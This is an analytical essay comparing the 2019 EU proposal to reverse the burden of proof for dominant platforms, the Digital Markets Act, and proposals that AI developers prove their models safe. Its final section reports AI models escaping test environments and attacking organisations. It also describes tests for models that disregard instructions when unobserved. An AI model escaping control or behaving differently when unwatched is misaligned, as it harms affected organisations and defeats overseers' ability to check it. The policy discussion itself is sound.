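# Reversing the burden of proof for dominant platforms as a precedent for AI developers

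## What the 2019 report proposed and why it was disputed

European Union law allows a company to become dominant on the strength of its products. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the abuse of a dominant position, for instance by shutting rivals out of a market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) define dominance as economic strength that lets a company act, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. An authority that suspects an abuse ordinarily has to prove it. In 2019 three academics advising the Commission, which enforces these rules, proposed reversing this burden of proof in some digital markets, so that the dominant company would have to justify its conduct.

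Some people make a similar argument about artificial intelligence. They want the companies that build the most capable models to show that those models are safe, rather than leaving a regulator to show that they are dangerous. Hardly any AI proposals seem to cite the 2019 report, so it is useful to that debate as a worked example from another field rather than as a documented influence.

### Who has to prove what

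The burden of proof is the duty to persuade the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose an online marketplace ranks its own goods above those of independent sellers, and a two-year investigation cannot establish whether the ranking drives the sellers out. The authority cannot find an abuse if it bears the burden, but it can on the same evidence if the marketplace bears it. Kalintiri, in *The Allocation of the Legal Burden in Article 101 TFEU Cases*, describes the choice of who bears the burden as a matter of policy, efficiency and fairness that can decide the outcome of litigation.

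A burden of production is a lighter duty to supply evidence or an explanation, without necessarily bearing the risk of losing if doubt remains. EU law already places a similar burden on dominant companies. In its 2007 *Microsoft* judgment, the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, held that a dominant company must raise any justification and support it with evidence, and that the Commission must then show why the justification fails.

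The standard of proof is a separate matter and concerns how convincing the evidence must be. A common standard is "more likely than not", which means a probability just above one half. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion the law draws from a stated fact unless the affected party disproves it. For example, under the case law that the European Commission summarises, a very large market share held over a sustained period, in particular 50% or more, is enough by itself to indicate dominance unless the circumstances are exceptional.

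Under Article 2 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main procedural law on competition, the burden of proving an infringement, including abuse of dominance, rests on the party or authority that alleges it (consolidated text on EUR-Lex, 2009). The same article places a different burden on companies seeking an exemption under Article 101 of the treaty, which prohibits anti-competitive agreements between companies but exempts those with sufficient benefits. A company that wants the exemption has to prove that it qualifies, so EU competition law already divides the burden in some cases. A dominant company can likewise raise an efficiency defence, arguing that the benefits of its conduct outweigh the harm to competition. The Commission's guidelines require that the benefits are verifiable, consumers get a fair share of them, the conduct is indispensable to achieving them, and effective competition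 survives.

### The proposal

The advisers were Jacques Crémer, an economist at Toulouse, Heike Schweitzer, a law professor in Berlin, and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, a data scientist at Imperial College London. Commissioner Margrethe Vestager had appointed them. Bird & Bird's *EC Expert Group calls for changes to antitrust enforcement in digital markets* dates their 133-page report, *Competition Policy for the Digital Era*, to 4 April 2019.

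The advisers first argued that three features of digital markets together make a large incumbent very hard to dislodge. The first is extreme returns to scale. Once a company has written a search engine or an app store, serving another million users costs comparatively little. The second is strong network effects. A service becomes more useful as more people use it, so a newcomer with a better or cheaper product still has to persuade users to move together. The third is data, which the incumbent collects while serving its customers and can use to improve the service and build new ones.

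This affected how the advisers weighed error costs, the harm done by forbidding beneficial conduct or allowing harmful conduct. In an ordinary market, wrongly allowing a practice may do limited damage because high profits attract new competitors, but the damage can last where entry is very hard. The advisers therefore wanted enforcers to lean towards prohibition and to make the incumbent prove that its conduct is good for competition. They limited this proposal to markets where barriers to entry are high and lasting and which show no tendency towards effective competition on their own.

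They placed the burden on the platform at three points.

- **Restrictions on using rival services.** Customers who use several platforms side by side, which economists call multi-homing, give a new entrant its chance. A dominant platform that prevents this or makes it unattractive would have to supply a solid efficiency defence.
- **Self-preferencing by a platform that acts as a regulator.** Self-preferencing is a platform's favouring of its own products over those of rivals that depend on it. The advisers compared large platforms to regulators because they write the rules under which other businesses meet their customers. Where such a platform is an especially important intermediary and barriers to entry are particularly high, it would have to prove that its self-preferencing has no long-run exclusionary effects on product markets.
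- **The general presumption.** On page 71 the advisers extend the idea to other potentially exclusionary conduct by dominant platforms in markets that meet their conditions. The platform would have to show that the conduct is justified.

A platform that restricts multi-homing must prove that the restriction has a benefit, but one that favors its own services must prove the absence of long-run harm in markets that may not have settled yet, which looks considerably harder.

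The advisers rejected far-reaching conduct rules for platforms still constrained by competition, arguing that many practices, possibly including self-preferencing, can help competition. They wanted efficiency defences fully explored, and they asked for strict case-by-case scrutiny of clauses that stop a seller from offering lower prices elsewhere, with no general reversal of the burden of proof. They preferred to adapt competition law to the new markets rather than replace it with broad regulation, since they thought Articles 101 and 102 were flexible enough.

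### The arithmetic on page 51

A numerical example illustrates the reasoning about error costs. An authority thinks a practice is 60% likely to be pro-competitive and 40% likely to be harmful. Forbidding it would cost society 10 if it is pro-competitive, and allowing it would cost 20 if it is harmful. The expected cost of forbidding is 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the expected cost of allowing is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the authority should forbid the practice even though it is probably pro-competitive.

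The general rule follows in two lines. Write *p* for the probability that the practice is harmful, C_forbid for the cost of wrongly forbidding it and C_allow for the cost of wrongly allowing it. Forbidding is the cheaper course when

(1 − *p*) × C_forbid < *p* × C_allow

and, rearranged, when

*p* > C_forbid / (C_forbid + C_allow).

If wrongly forbidding a practice costs 10 and wrongly allowing it costs 20, the threshold for prohibition is 10/30, or one third, and a 40% probability of harm exceeds it. The familiar "more likely than not" standard sets the threshold at one half, which assumes that the two errors cost the same. The result depends on the figures, which the advisers chose for illustration. At a 40% probability of harm, prohibition makes sense only if wrongly allowing the practice costs more than 15, one and a half times the cost of wrongly forbidding it.

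The calculation concerns the standard of proof and does not determine who should bear the burden. If the Commission keeps the burden but has to show only that the probability of harm is above one third, it wins in the example, where that probability is 40%, and the practice is prohibited. If the ordinary standard applies but the burden moves to the platform, the platform has to show that its practice is more likely than not pro-competitive. The probability of that is 60%, so the platform wins and the practice is allowed. Reversing the burden alone therefore gives the opposite result to the one the advisers derived. To reproduce their result, the standard would also have to change, so that the platform had to prove its case to a probability of at least two thirds.

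The burden of proof matters when the evidence is too poor for anyone to estimate the probability of harm with confidence, so shifting it needs a further reason. The obvious one is that the platform holds the evidence, such as its ranking experiments, internal forecasts and reasons for design changes, and can produce it far more easily than an authority can obtain it. This is plausible for large platforms, but it primarily supports a burden of production. Making the platform lose whenever doubt remains also requires judging that, in these markets, allowing a practice whose effects are uncertain is more dangerous than stopping it.

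The advisers did not want officials to repeat this calculation for each case. They thought that general insights about which errors do more harm should be turned into legal tests that companies can know in advance. That is sensible for legal certainty, but it makes estimating the harm correctly more important, because a presumption based on a wrong guess will be wrong across a whole class of cases.

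### The objections and the replies

Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, a competition-law scholar whose doctorate Schweitzer had supervised, responded the next day in a post on Chillin'Competition, *The report on ‘Competition policy for the digital era’ is out*, and declared no interests. Stavros Makris, of the European University Institute, defended the report in the comments. Their short exchange makes clear where they disagree.

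Colomo first objected that the three features are not new. Telecoms and energy networks also have large returns to scale, economists have studied network effects for decades, and the EU courts have dealt with both without letting the Commission presume harm. In *Deutsche Telekom*, a case from a sector with features of natural monopoly, the Court of Justice required proof of likely anti-competitive effects. Makris replied that the advisers never claimed that scale and network effects exist only online. Makris argued that their combination with large-scale data, machine learning and algorithms is new, and that it produces new business models and new ways of excluding rivals. Colomo agreed that this was plausible but said it was only a conjecture.

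Another reader made the simpler point that the natural monopolies in question have their prices controlled. This weakens the telecoms comparison more than Colomo acknowledged. Competition law could keep its ordinary burden of proof in those industries partly because a sector regulator also oversaw them, and in 2019 no comparable regulator oversaw search engines or app stores. But the point supports regulation at least as well as it supports a reversed burden, and the advisers had said that they preferred a reversed burden.

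Colomo said he had read the report's economic chapter several times and found no support for the premise that digital markets are special. He argued that if an authority may act without expert consensus, courts cannot review its decisions properly and interested companies can capture it more easily. He also pointed to dominant positions that had faded, such as those of Windows, once the main gateway to computing, and of pay-television operators. Makris asked whether enforcers should wait until no reasonable person disagrees, and why an authority should not ask a company to explain an ambiguous practice when competition is already weak.

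Makris's question is a good one, but it supports less than the advisers proposed. Requiring a company to explain itself is a burden of production, which few people would object to and EU courts already impose to a large extent. Colomo contested the further rule that the company loses if its explanation leaves the matter in doubt.

The decline of Windows may also be partly due to antitrust enforcement, which complicates its use as evidence for patience. Steven Salop, an American antitrust scholar, argues in *Dominant Digital Platforms* (2021) that the US government's case against Microsoft helped Google and other internet services enter the market. Salop gives two further reasons for thinking that wrongly allowing harmful conduct is the worse mistake. Exclusionary conduct raises barriers to entry, which makes monopolised markets less likely to correct themselves. A monopolist also has much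 more money at stake in a lawsuit than a would-be entrant, so it spends more on the litigation and wins more often than the merits warrant. Nobody can reconstruct how an excluded product would have developed, which limits the evidence anyone can demand. The US appeals court in the *Microsoft* case declined to require such a reconstruction, reasoning that the requirement would reward monopolists for acting earlier against their rivals.

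These arguments support a high C_allow but do not measure it, and the advisers acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence of the cost of entrenching incumbents. In a joint interview with Crémer (de Streel, Padilla and Crémer, *How to make competition policy fit for the digital age?*, 2020), Jorge Padilla, an economist at the consultancy Compass Lexecon, said that most practitioners thought the costs of under-enforcement might be very high. He also said that economists had not established when self-preferencing is a problem, or why it should worry anyone more on a platform than on a supermarket shelf full of own-brand goods. The evidence available in 2019 therefore gave respectable support for leaning towards prohibition but only weak support for any particular threshold.

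Colomo's remaining objection was that the advisers had presented a change in the law as a change in policy. Changing what the Commission must prove changes the law, Colomo argued, and only the Court of Justice can approve that. Makris compared the proposals to William Baxter's decision to stop pursuing restraints between suppliers and distributors when he ran antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department in the early 1980s. Colomo answered that Baxter had only chosen which cases to bring and had not changed the legal tests. By the end, the two agreed that at least some of the proposals would need new case law.

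Alfonso Lamadrid de Pablo, a Brussels lawyer who co-writes the same blog, made the legal argument more forcefully that October in *Shortcuts and Courts in the Era of Digitization* (Lamadrid de Pablo, 2019). He disclosed that the recommendations would directly or indirectly affect his clients, including digital platforms, and stated that his views were personal and unpaid. This interest is relevant, but most of his arguments can be checked independently.

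The main objection was that reversing the burden undoes the presumption of innocence. European lawyers treat competition proceedings as quasi-criminal because the fines are so severe, and Lamadrid de Pablo called a shift of the burden in such a setting unheard of in jurisdictions under the rule of law. This seems overstated. In a 2017 OECD discussion, the EU defended the presumptions in its competition law as compatible with the presumption of innocence, and said that they speed up proceedings and make complex questions manageable. The objection is stronger against the 2019 proposal, because a presumption normally starts from something the authority has proved about the conduct, while this one would start largely from the company's position and the structure of its market.

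Lamadrid de Pablo's observation in the same article that no merger and no conduct by a single company had ever been cleared because of an efficiency defence, in more than sixty years of EU enforcement, is harder to answer. This record probably makes the defence look more hopeless than it is, because authorities may drop cases quietly when a company's explanation convinces them. But if a platform can rebut a presumption only with a defence that has never been seen to succeed, the presumption works much like a ban. The advisers insisted on fully exploring efficiency defences to prevent this, but they did not explain what would make authorities more receptive to them.

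Lamadrid de Pablo also saw a tension in the proposal. The advisers wanted less emphasis on defining markets precisely, because digital markets shift quickly, yet they made dominance the trigger for a much harsher rule. If a dominant company is going to lose the benefit of the doubt, dominance ought to be established more rigorously. That seems right, and it applies to any scheme that reverses the burden of proof based on status.

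### What became of it under Article 102

In September 2024 the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's decision against Google for favouring its own comparison-shopping service. The Commission bore the burden of proof in that case, and the Court did not accept that self-preferencing is always abusive.

According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026), the Commission's 2024 draft guidelines would have presumed exclusionary effects for five kinds of practice: exclusive dealing, exclusivity rebates, predatory pricing, margin squeeze (leaving rivals too little room between wholesale and retail prices) and some forms of tying one product to another. The dominant company would have had to prove that its conduct could not exclude rivals. De Ridder, in *Varieties of an Effects-Based Approach to Abuse of Dominance*, read the draft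 as easing the Commission's task after serious defeats in court, without giving up the principle that effects matter. Other commentators were more critical. The final version of September 2026 softens the approach somewhat but keeps some presumptions. For example, the burden still shifts to the dominant firm in cases of exclusive dealing, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026).

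The draft's presumptions applied to five types of conduct in any industry, and self-preferencing was not one of them. The advisers had wanted the burden of proof to depend on the kind of market. Colomo's view on who decides has held up, since the European Commission accepts in the final text that its reading of unsettled points does not bind the EU courts.

Crémer's position had shifted a little by 2020. In the interview with de Streel and colleagues, he said he expected everyone involved to make mistakes but thought doing nothing would be a worse mistake. He also wanted much faster decisions, and accepted that these might require more regulation, or rules that make some conduct illegal regardless of its effects. EU legislators were by then moving in a similar direction, towards what became the Digital Markets Act.

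## What the Digital Markets Act kept and changed

### From the report to the law

Vestager showed public interest in the advisers' proposal within months. A late 2019 commentary by the law firm Linklaters, *EU antitrust chief's potential reversal of "burden of proof" for big tech*, reports that she was examining their recommendations and had made no decision. She had also suggested that companies such as Google were "de facto regulators" of their markets and should accept extra responsibilities, which is close to the advisers' comparison.

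Linklaters opposed reversing the burden of proof, partly on practical grounds. The firm asked how long a high market share would have to last before the rule applied, and to what standard a company would have to prove that its conduct helped competition. It warned that if Google had to prove this before putting a map on its search page, users might get the map late or not at all.

The Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act in December 2020 (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2020)842*). The final text is *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). It covers ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, online marketplaces, operating systems and social networks. A company that the Commission designates as a gatekeeper for such a service has to follow a fixed list of duties.

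It is hard to say how much of this came from the 2019 report. Vestager's remarks show that the responsible commissioner took the report seriously, but not that the drafters took any provision from it. The other evidence is mainly that the law's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, describe the problem much as the advisers did. The recitals in the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the text as of that July, list extreme economies of scale, very strong network effects and advantages from data. The similarity is weak evidence of influence, because economists had worked with these ideas for decades and, according to recital 6, some national legislators had already acted on similar concerns.

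The legislators also chose an instrument that the advisers had argued against. According to Recital 5, enforcement under Articles 101 and 102 comes after the conduct, requires a long investigation of each case and does not cover powerful companies that are not legally dominant.

### Who has to show what

A company qualifies as a gatekeeper if it meets three requirements, and Article 3(2) presumes each of them from figures.

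| Requirement | Figures that trigger the presumption |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service available in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach their customers | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
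| An entrenched and durable position | Both user figures reached in each of the last three financial years |

A company must notify the Commission within two months of meeting the thresholds, and the Commission must designate it within 45 working days of receiving complete information. Officials do not have to define a market, prove dominance or show harm. Lamadrid de Pablo had argued that a harsher rule called for a more rigorous test of dominance, but the legislators instead replaced that test with numerical thresholds. These settle Linklaters' question about which companies the rule covers, but they can also catch services that are large without being gateways.

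Below the thresholds, the Commission has to investigate and establish the three requirements itself. It did this for iPadOS, Apple's operating system for tablets, in April 2024.

A company above the thresholds can present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its service, exceptionally, does not meet the requirements. The EU AI Act later reused this wording almost unchanged for the most capable models. Under Recital 23, the company bears "the burden of adducing evidence", and the Commission should discard arguments about market definition or efficiency. If the arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption, the Commission may reject them within the same 45 working days. If they do, the Commission can open a market investigation, which it aims to finish within five months. It then designates any company that "was not able to demonstrate" that its service falls outside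 the requirements. An inconclusive investigation therefore ends in designation, so the company bears a full burden of proof on this point.

The duties take effect six months after designation. Three of them cover practices that the 2019 advisers had discussed, and the Act is stricter on all three.

- The advisers would have let a platform defend its self-preferencing by proving that it had no long-run exclusionary effects. Article 6(5) bans the practice in rankings outright.
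- They would have accepted a solid efficiency defence for restrictions on using rival services. Article 6(6) forbids gatekeepers to restrict users from switching between the apps and services they reach through the platform, and offers no such defence.
- They wanted case-by-case scrutiny of clauses that stop sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere. Article 5(3) prohibits gatekeepers from imposing them.

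Article 8(1) requires the gatekeeper to "ensure and demonstrate compliance" with its duties. Under Article 11, it must send the Commission a detailed report on its measures within six months and update the report at least once a year. Some duties have exceptions that the gatekeeper must justify. For example, a gatekeeper that makes a phone's operating system must allow outside app stores, but may take strictly necessary and proportionate steps to stop them from endangering the device.

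The general exemptions are narrow. Under Article 9, the Commission may suspend a duty if the gatekeeper demonstrates that complying would endanger the economic viability of its EU business because of exceptional circumstances beyond its control. Article 10 allows exemptions only on grounds of public health or public security. The Commission reviews suspensions and exemptions at least once a year. A gatekeeper cannot use either article to argue that a banned practice is good for consumers.

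Under Article 29, the Commission must set out preliminary findings and hear the gatekeeper before it can find that the gatekeeper has not complied. It can then impose a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeated infringement. The grounds listed in Article 29 include breaches of Articles 5, 6 and 7 but not a failure to demonstrate compliance under Article 8(1). This suggests that the Commission still bears the burden of proof, although the word "demonstrate" gives it some room to argue otherwise.

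The Commission's first fine on Apple under the Act shows how the work of proof can be divided between the regulator and the company. According to its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 over limits on app developers who wanted to tell customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store. The Commission identified the restrictions and concluded that Apple had failed to demonstrate that they were objectively necessary and proportionate. Apple has challenged the decision in court. Article 5(4), the duty in question, contains no express exception for justified restrictions, so the Commission seems to have considered a justification that the article does not mention, with the burden on Apple.

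### Does the Act reverse the burden?

Commentators disagree about whether the Act reverses the burden of proof, partly because they have different stages in mind. An expert panel that examined the Commission's proposal said in 2021 that it did not. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) comes close to the opposite view. Schrepel, a critic of the Act, calls its designation procedure the inverse of Article 102 in four respects: who bears the burden, how strong the showing must be, when the company can produce its evidence, and what the authority must do with that evidence.

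Schrepel's description fits the text of Article 3(5), but it concerns only whether a company is a gatekeeper. It does not show that a gatekeeper has to disprove an infringement.

In *The Reversal of the Burden of Production in Digital Regulation* (2025), the competition-law scholar Alba Ribera Martínez argues that the Act reverses only the burden of production. On this account, the law makes the platform disclose and explain first because it knows far more about its own systems than the regulator does. The regulator can then leave alone the cases where compliance is self-evident and concentrate on those where the two sides reasonably disagree and go on to argue their cases as usual.

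This describes the duty to report on compliance well, but it is less convincing for designation, where the company loses if it still cannot demonstrate its case after a full investigation. Ribera Martínez also writes that gatekeepers must reverse a factual presumption that they do not comply. That would be more than a burden of production, and the Act's articles contain no such presumption.

Ribera Martínez identifies a real weakness: the EU has no penalty comparable to those Britain and Japan can impose for inadequate disclosure alone. Article 30 partly fills this gap by allowing fines of up to 1% of turnover for incomplete or misleading answers to certain formal requests. But those fines don't cover the annual compliance report, the main document in which gatekeepers have to explain themselves.

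Another reading is that the Act goes beyond reversing the burden of proof, and this seems right for most of the duties. Under recital 11, the Act applies independently of the "actual, potential or presumed effects" of a gatekeeper's conduct on competition. Suppose Google could prove that placing its own shopping results first saves users time and will never drive out a rival. That proof would have satisfied the 2019 advisers, but it would not be a defence under Article 6(5), because nobody bears a burden of proof about the effects of self-preferencing under that article. This is also the most natural way to understand the expert panel's remark.

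The legislators decided in advance, for a whole class of companies, that wrongly allowing these practices is a worse mistake than wrongly forbidding them. A company can dispute whether it belongs to the class, but it has little room to show that the judgment is wrong in its own case. This removes the need to answer Linklaters' question about how anyone would prove that conduct is pro-competitive, but it also means that the Act forbids some pro-competitive conduct.

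The Digital Markets Act nearly reverses the 2019 proposal, which would have required the authority to prove that a platform was dominant and the platform to prove that its conduct was justified. Under the Act, a large company must prove that it is not a gatekeeper, and a gatekeeper usually cannot justify conduct the Act prohibits.

Germany stayed closer to the advisers' design. Under section 19a of its competition act, in force since January 2021, the Federal Cartel Office must first establish that a company is of paramount significance for competition across markets. It may then prohibit listed practices, including self-preferencing, unless the company, which bears the burden of proof, shows that they are objectively justified. Recital 10 of the Digital Markets Act leaves room for national competition rules that assess companies individually and let them justify their behaviour. Both models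 therefore operate in the EU, and the German one is the better example of a reversed burden of proof over conduct.

### How rebuttals have fared

Most attempts to rebut the presumption have succeeded. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of the Act's first years, reports 15 rebuttals by April 2026. The Commission accepted seven outright, rejected three and opened market investigations into the other five, which concerned Apple's iMessage, Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service, and the social network X. It closed all five investigations in 2024 without designating the services, so 12 of the 15 services avoided designation.

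Google and Microsoft were among the first companies to rebut the Act's gatekeeper presumption, for Gmail and Outlook.com. The Commission accepted that email runs on open standards and that neither service, as it then worked, was an important gateway for businesses. That approach seems more lenient than recital 23, under which only arguments directly related to the quantitative criteria should count.

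On 27 November 2025, Apple notified the Commission that Apple Ads and Apple Maps had crossed the thresholds and, in its latest rebuttal, argued that neither was an important gateway. The Commission agreed about ten weeks later, on 5 February 2026.

Rebutting the presumption is probably harder than this success rate suggests, because companies choose which services to contest and accepted designation for many of the 23 services now on the list. Still, some rebuttals have succeeded, whereas the efficiency defence under EU competition law had never cleared a merger or a company's unilateral conduct, as Lamadrid de Pablo observed. One likely reason is that a rebuttal addresses a narrower question. Apple could use facts about how businesses use its maps, and did not have to prove that a practice does more good than harm across a whole market.

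The presumption can also stop applying when the facts change. Meta removed business users from Facebook Marketplace, and in April 2025 the Commission took the service off the list after finding that it had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024.

Competitors have had little success challenging an accepted rebuttal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper* that on 2 September 2026 the General Court rejected a challenge by Opera, a rival browser maker. The Browser Choice Alliance, which campaigns for Edge's designation, objects in *EU court ruling preserves status quo* that Edge had met all the quantitative thresholds. It had, but a rebuttal is only relevant to a service that has met them.

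ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the main company to have lost. The Commission designated it in September 2023 and rejected its rebuttal. ByteDance argued that TikTok did not yet have an entrenched position, but the General Court dismissed its case on 17 July 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok must comply with EU Digital Markets Act*). The court required arguments that call the presumption into question "with a high degree of plausibility". Schrepel searched 1,061 EU competition judgments and found that phrase in no other, so companies cannot use earlier case law to judge how demanding the standard is.

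ByteDance appealed. At the hearing in May 2026, its lawyers argued that a company need only "call into question" its status rather than disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). They also relied on the multi-homing that the 2019 advisers had wanted to protect. They said 70% to 80% of TikTok's users also use several other platforms, so businesses can reach them elsewhere (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). The Commission's lawyer replied that particular groups of users may still depend on TikTok. Both claims can be true, in which case the outcome depends largely on the standard of proof.

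In October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended dismissing the appeal on the points he examined. He would require a company's arguments to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses", and to be submitted in full with the original notification. He reads Article 3(5) more favourably to companies. It provides that the Commission "may" open an investigation when a company's arguments are strong enough, and he interprets this as an obligation. The opinion does not bind the Court, which has not yet given judgment.

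### The Act and AI services

The Act can already affect AI companies, but only on matters of competition. A gatekeeper can comply with every duty it imposes without providing any evidence that its models are safe.

On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened two proceedings to specify what Google has to do. The first concerns Article 6(7), under which Google must give other developers free and effective access to the hardware and software features that Android controls. This matters for AI assistants, which are much more useful if they can work with the rest of a phone. The second concerns Article 6(11), under which Google must share anonymised search data with competing search engines on fair terms. The Commission is considering whether AI chatbots that offer search should qualify for this data.

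In proceedings of this kind, the Commission must propose concrete measures, explain them and ensure that they are effective and proportionate. It does not use the procedure to impose fines. The burden shifts to Google if it wants to limit access on security grounds, because Article 6(7) permits measures to protect the system's integrity only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate and Google justifies them.

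For its 2026 review, the European Commission also asked companies and the public whether the Act needs new rules for AI. Many respondents wanted firm enforcement of the existing duties. Many others wanted changes, such as a new category of core platform service for generative AI, which would cover chatbots and the models behind them. A smaller group, including the gatekeepers, called for caution because they consider the sector young and competitive.

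The Commission is considering whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants. Virtual assistants are already on the Act's list, although no company has notified one that meets the thresholds. The Commission has not proposed a new category, but it may open a market investigation into adding one for AI services.

The third presumption requires three years above the user thresholds, which some respondents argued is too slow for AI platforms. The Commission can impose a limited set of duties earlier if it shows that a company will foreseeably become entrenched, but it had not used this power by the time of the review.

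## The case for placing the burden on AI developers

People who want AI developers to bear the burden of showing whether their models are safe argue that developers know the most about their models, that the harm could be severe and hard to undo, and that outsiders cannot prove the danger in time. The Digital Markets Act does not settle who should bear that burden for AI models.

### The argument and its overlap with the 2019 report

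Incidents in 2026 support the point about knowledge, because outsiders depended heavily on what the companies chose to tell them. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). In September Google reported a similar incident with its Gemini model. OpenAI did not submit a report that the EU AI Act required about another escape in May (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

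Supporters fear different harms. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) is mainly concerned with catastrophes that no fine could remedy, such as biological weapons made with AI or systems that escape human control. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the technology industry, writes more about discrimination in housing, credit and health care, and about the power of a few large companies.

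The argument about time is probably the strongest of the three. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. To prove that a model is dangerous, a unit of that size has to find a dangerous capability, reproduce it and defend the finding against a developer with far greater resources, while people keep using the model. If the developer has to prove that the model is safe before releasing it, the public is not exposed to the model during a long dispute.

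One can accept these premises without supporting a reversal of the burden of proof. In a September 2026 letter to US Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what the models can do (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, which could work whoever bears the burden of proof.

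The point about knowledge applies to platforms almost unchanged and, as with AI developers, mainly supports a burden of production. The complaint about slow enforcement also applies to platforms, since Crémer wanted much faster decisions and EU legislators cited the length of investigations as a reason for the Digital Markets Act.

The two cases are less alike in the harms they address. The 2019 advisers worried about entrenched market power, but the argument about AI doesn't depend on a company being dominant, because a start-up with few customers could release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The advisers also wanted more competition to discipline platforms, whereas Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that competition between AI companies keeps up the pressure to move quickly. More competition could therefore ease the platform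 problem but worsen the AI one.

Proposed risk thresholds for AI imply a much larger harm than the 2019 report assumed. In that report's example, wrongly allowing a practice did twice as much harm as wrongly forbidding it, which put the threshold for prohibition at a one-third probability of harm. Wasil and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that developers should have to keep the risk of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons below 1 in 100,000. Under the report's formula, a threshold that low minimises expected harm if wrongly allowing the model does about 100,000 times as much harm as wrongly forbidding it. That is plausible for a pandemic that kills millions. Their illustrative threshold for a widespread increase in discrimination is 1 in 10,000, and a ratio of 10,000 is much harder to defend there if the alternative is to withhold a useful model.

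### What the proposals would require

In 2023 AI Now called for companies to "affirmatively demonstrate that they are not doing harm". But it describes a more modest due-diligence approach, in which firms demonstrate that they comply with the law. It compares this with finance, where repeated crises led to a consensus that companies should have to show they are mitigating harms. Proving compliance with a known rule is far easier than proving the absence of harm, especially for a general-purpose model with millions of users.

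AI Now also cites food and medicine as precedents, and it wants merger law to require companies to show that their deals are not anti-competitive. Much like the 2019 advisers, it says that large technology companies keep their power through data, scale and network effects. But it justifies placing the burden on AI companies mainly by comparison with finance, food and medicine.

Later that year AI Now and two US advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), proposed a more detailed plan in Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023). Companies would have to document how they look for foreseeable harms, propose ways to reduce them and show that their systems work as advertised. Regulators could demand further tests or changes before approving a system. After release, companies would have to monitor risks continuously and undergo annual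 assessments with independent audits.

The three groups used US drug approval as their guide, where about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials is approved, but said they were not necessarily calling for an equivalent agency for AI. Separately, they used the vocabulary of competition law in proposing to ban "gatekeepers" from self-preferencing in AI. Their framework contains no mention of the 2019 report or the Digital Markets Act.

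Wasil and colleagues put more of the work on the regulator, which would choose the risk categories and set a threshold for each. The developer would have to show that it stays below those thresholds. Its evidence could include the model's outputs, internal workings and training, as well as the developer's information security, safety culture and emergency plans. In one proposed test, a developer would examine models that behave identically on the chosen inputs, although some disregard instructions when they infer that nobody is paying attention. The developer's tools would have to identify those models from their internal workings alone. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no research results on models' internal workings that could meaningfully strengthen a developer's case.

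Proponents of placing the burden on AI developers cite nuclear power, aviation, safety-related electronics and infant cribs as precedents. US reactor designers, for example, must show that core damage is likely to occur less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate such a figure because they understand how a reactor fails. For an AI model, testing alone would rarely be enough to establish one. Even if independent trials could reveal a particular failure, a developer would need to run about 300,000 without seeing it to show, with 95% confidence, that it happens less than once in 100,000 trials.

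A developer therefore also needs to explain why the model should be safe. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026), Buhl and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers use safety cases to show that they meet a regulator's standards. A duty to submit a safety case is only a burden of production unless the regulator must also refuse a model when the case leaves doubt about whether it is safe enough.

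California legislators considered a narrower rule in 2024. An early version of Senate Bill 1047 exempted a model from most of the bill's duties if its developer made a "positive safety determination", which required reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability. Developers that could not do this had to take precautions but could still build their models. Later amendments removed the term, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

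Members of Congress have since taken up related ideas. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were discussing whether the commerce secretary should be able to request proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer could provide such proof without proving that its model is safe. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A licensing system usually puts the burden of proof on the applicant, but the weight of that burden depends on the test for approval.

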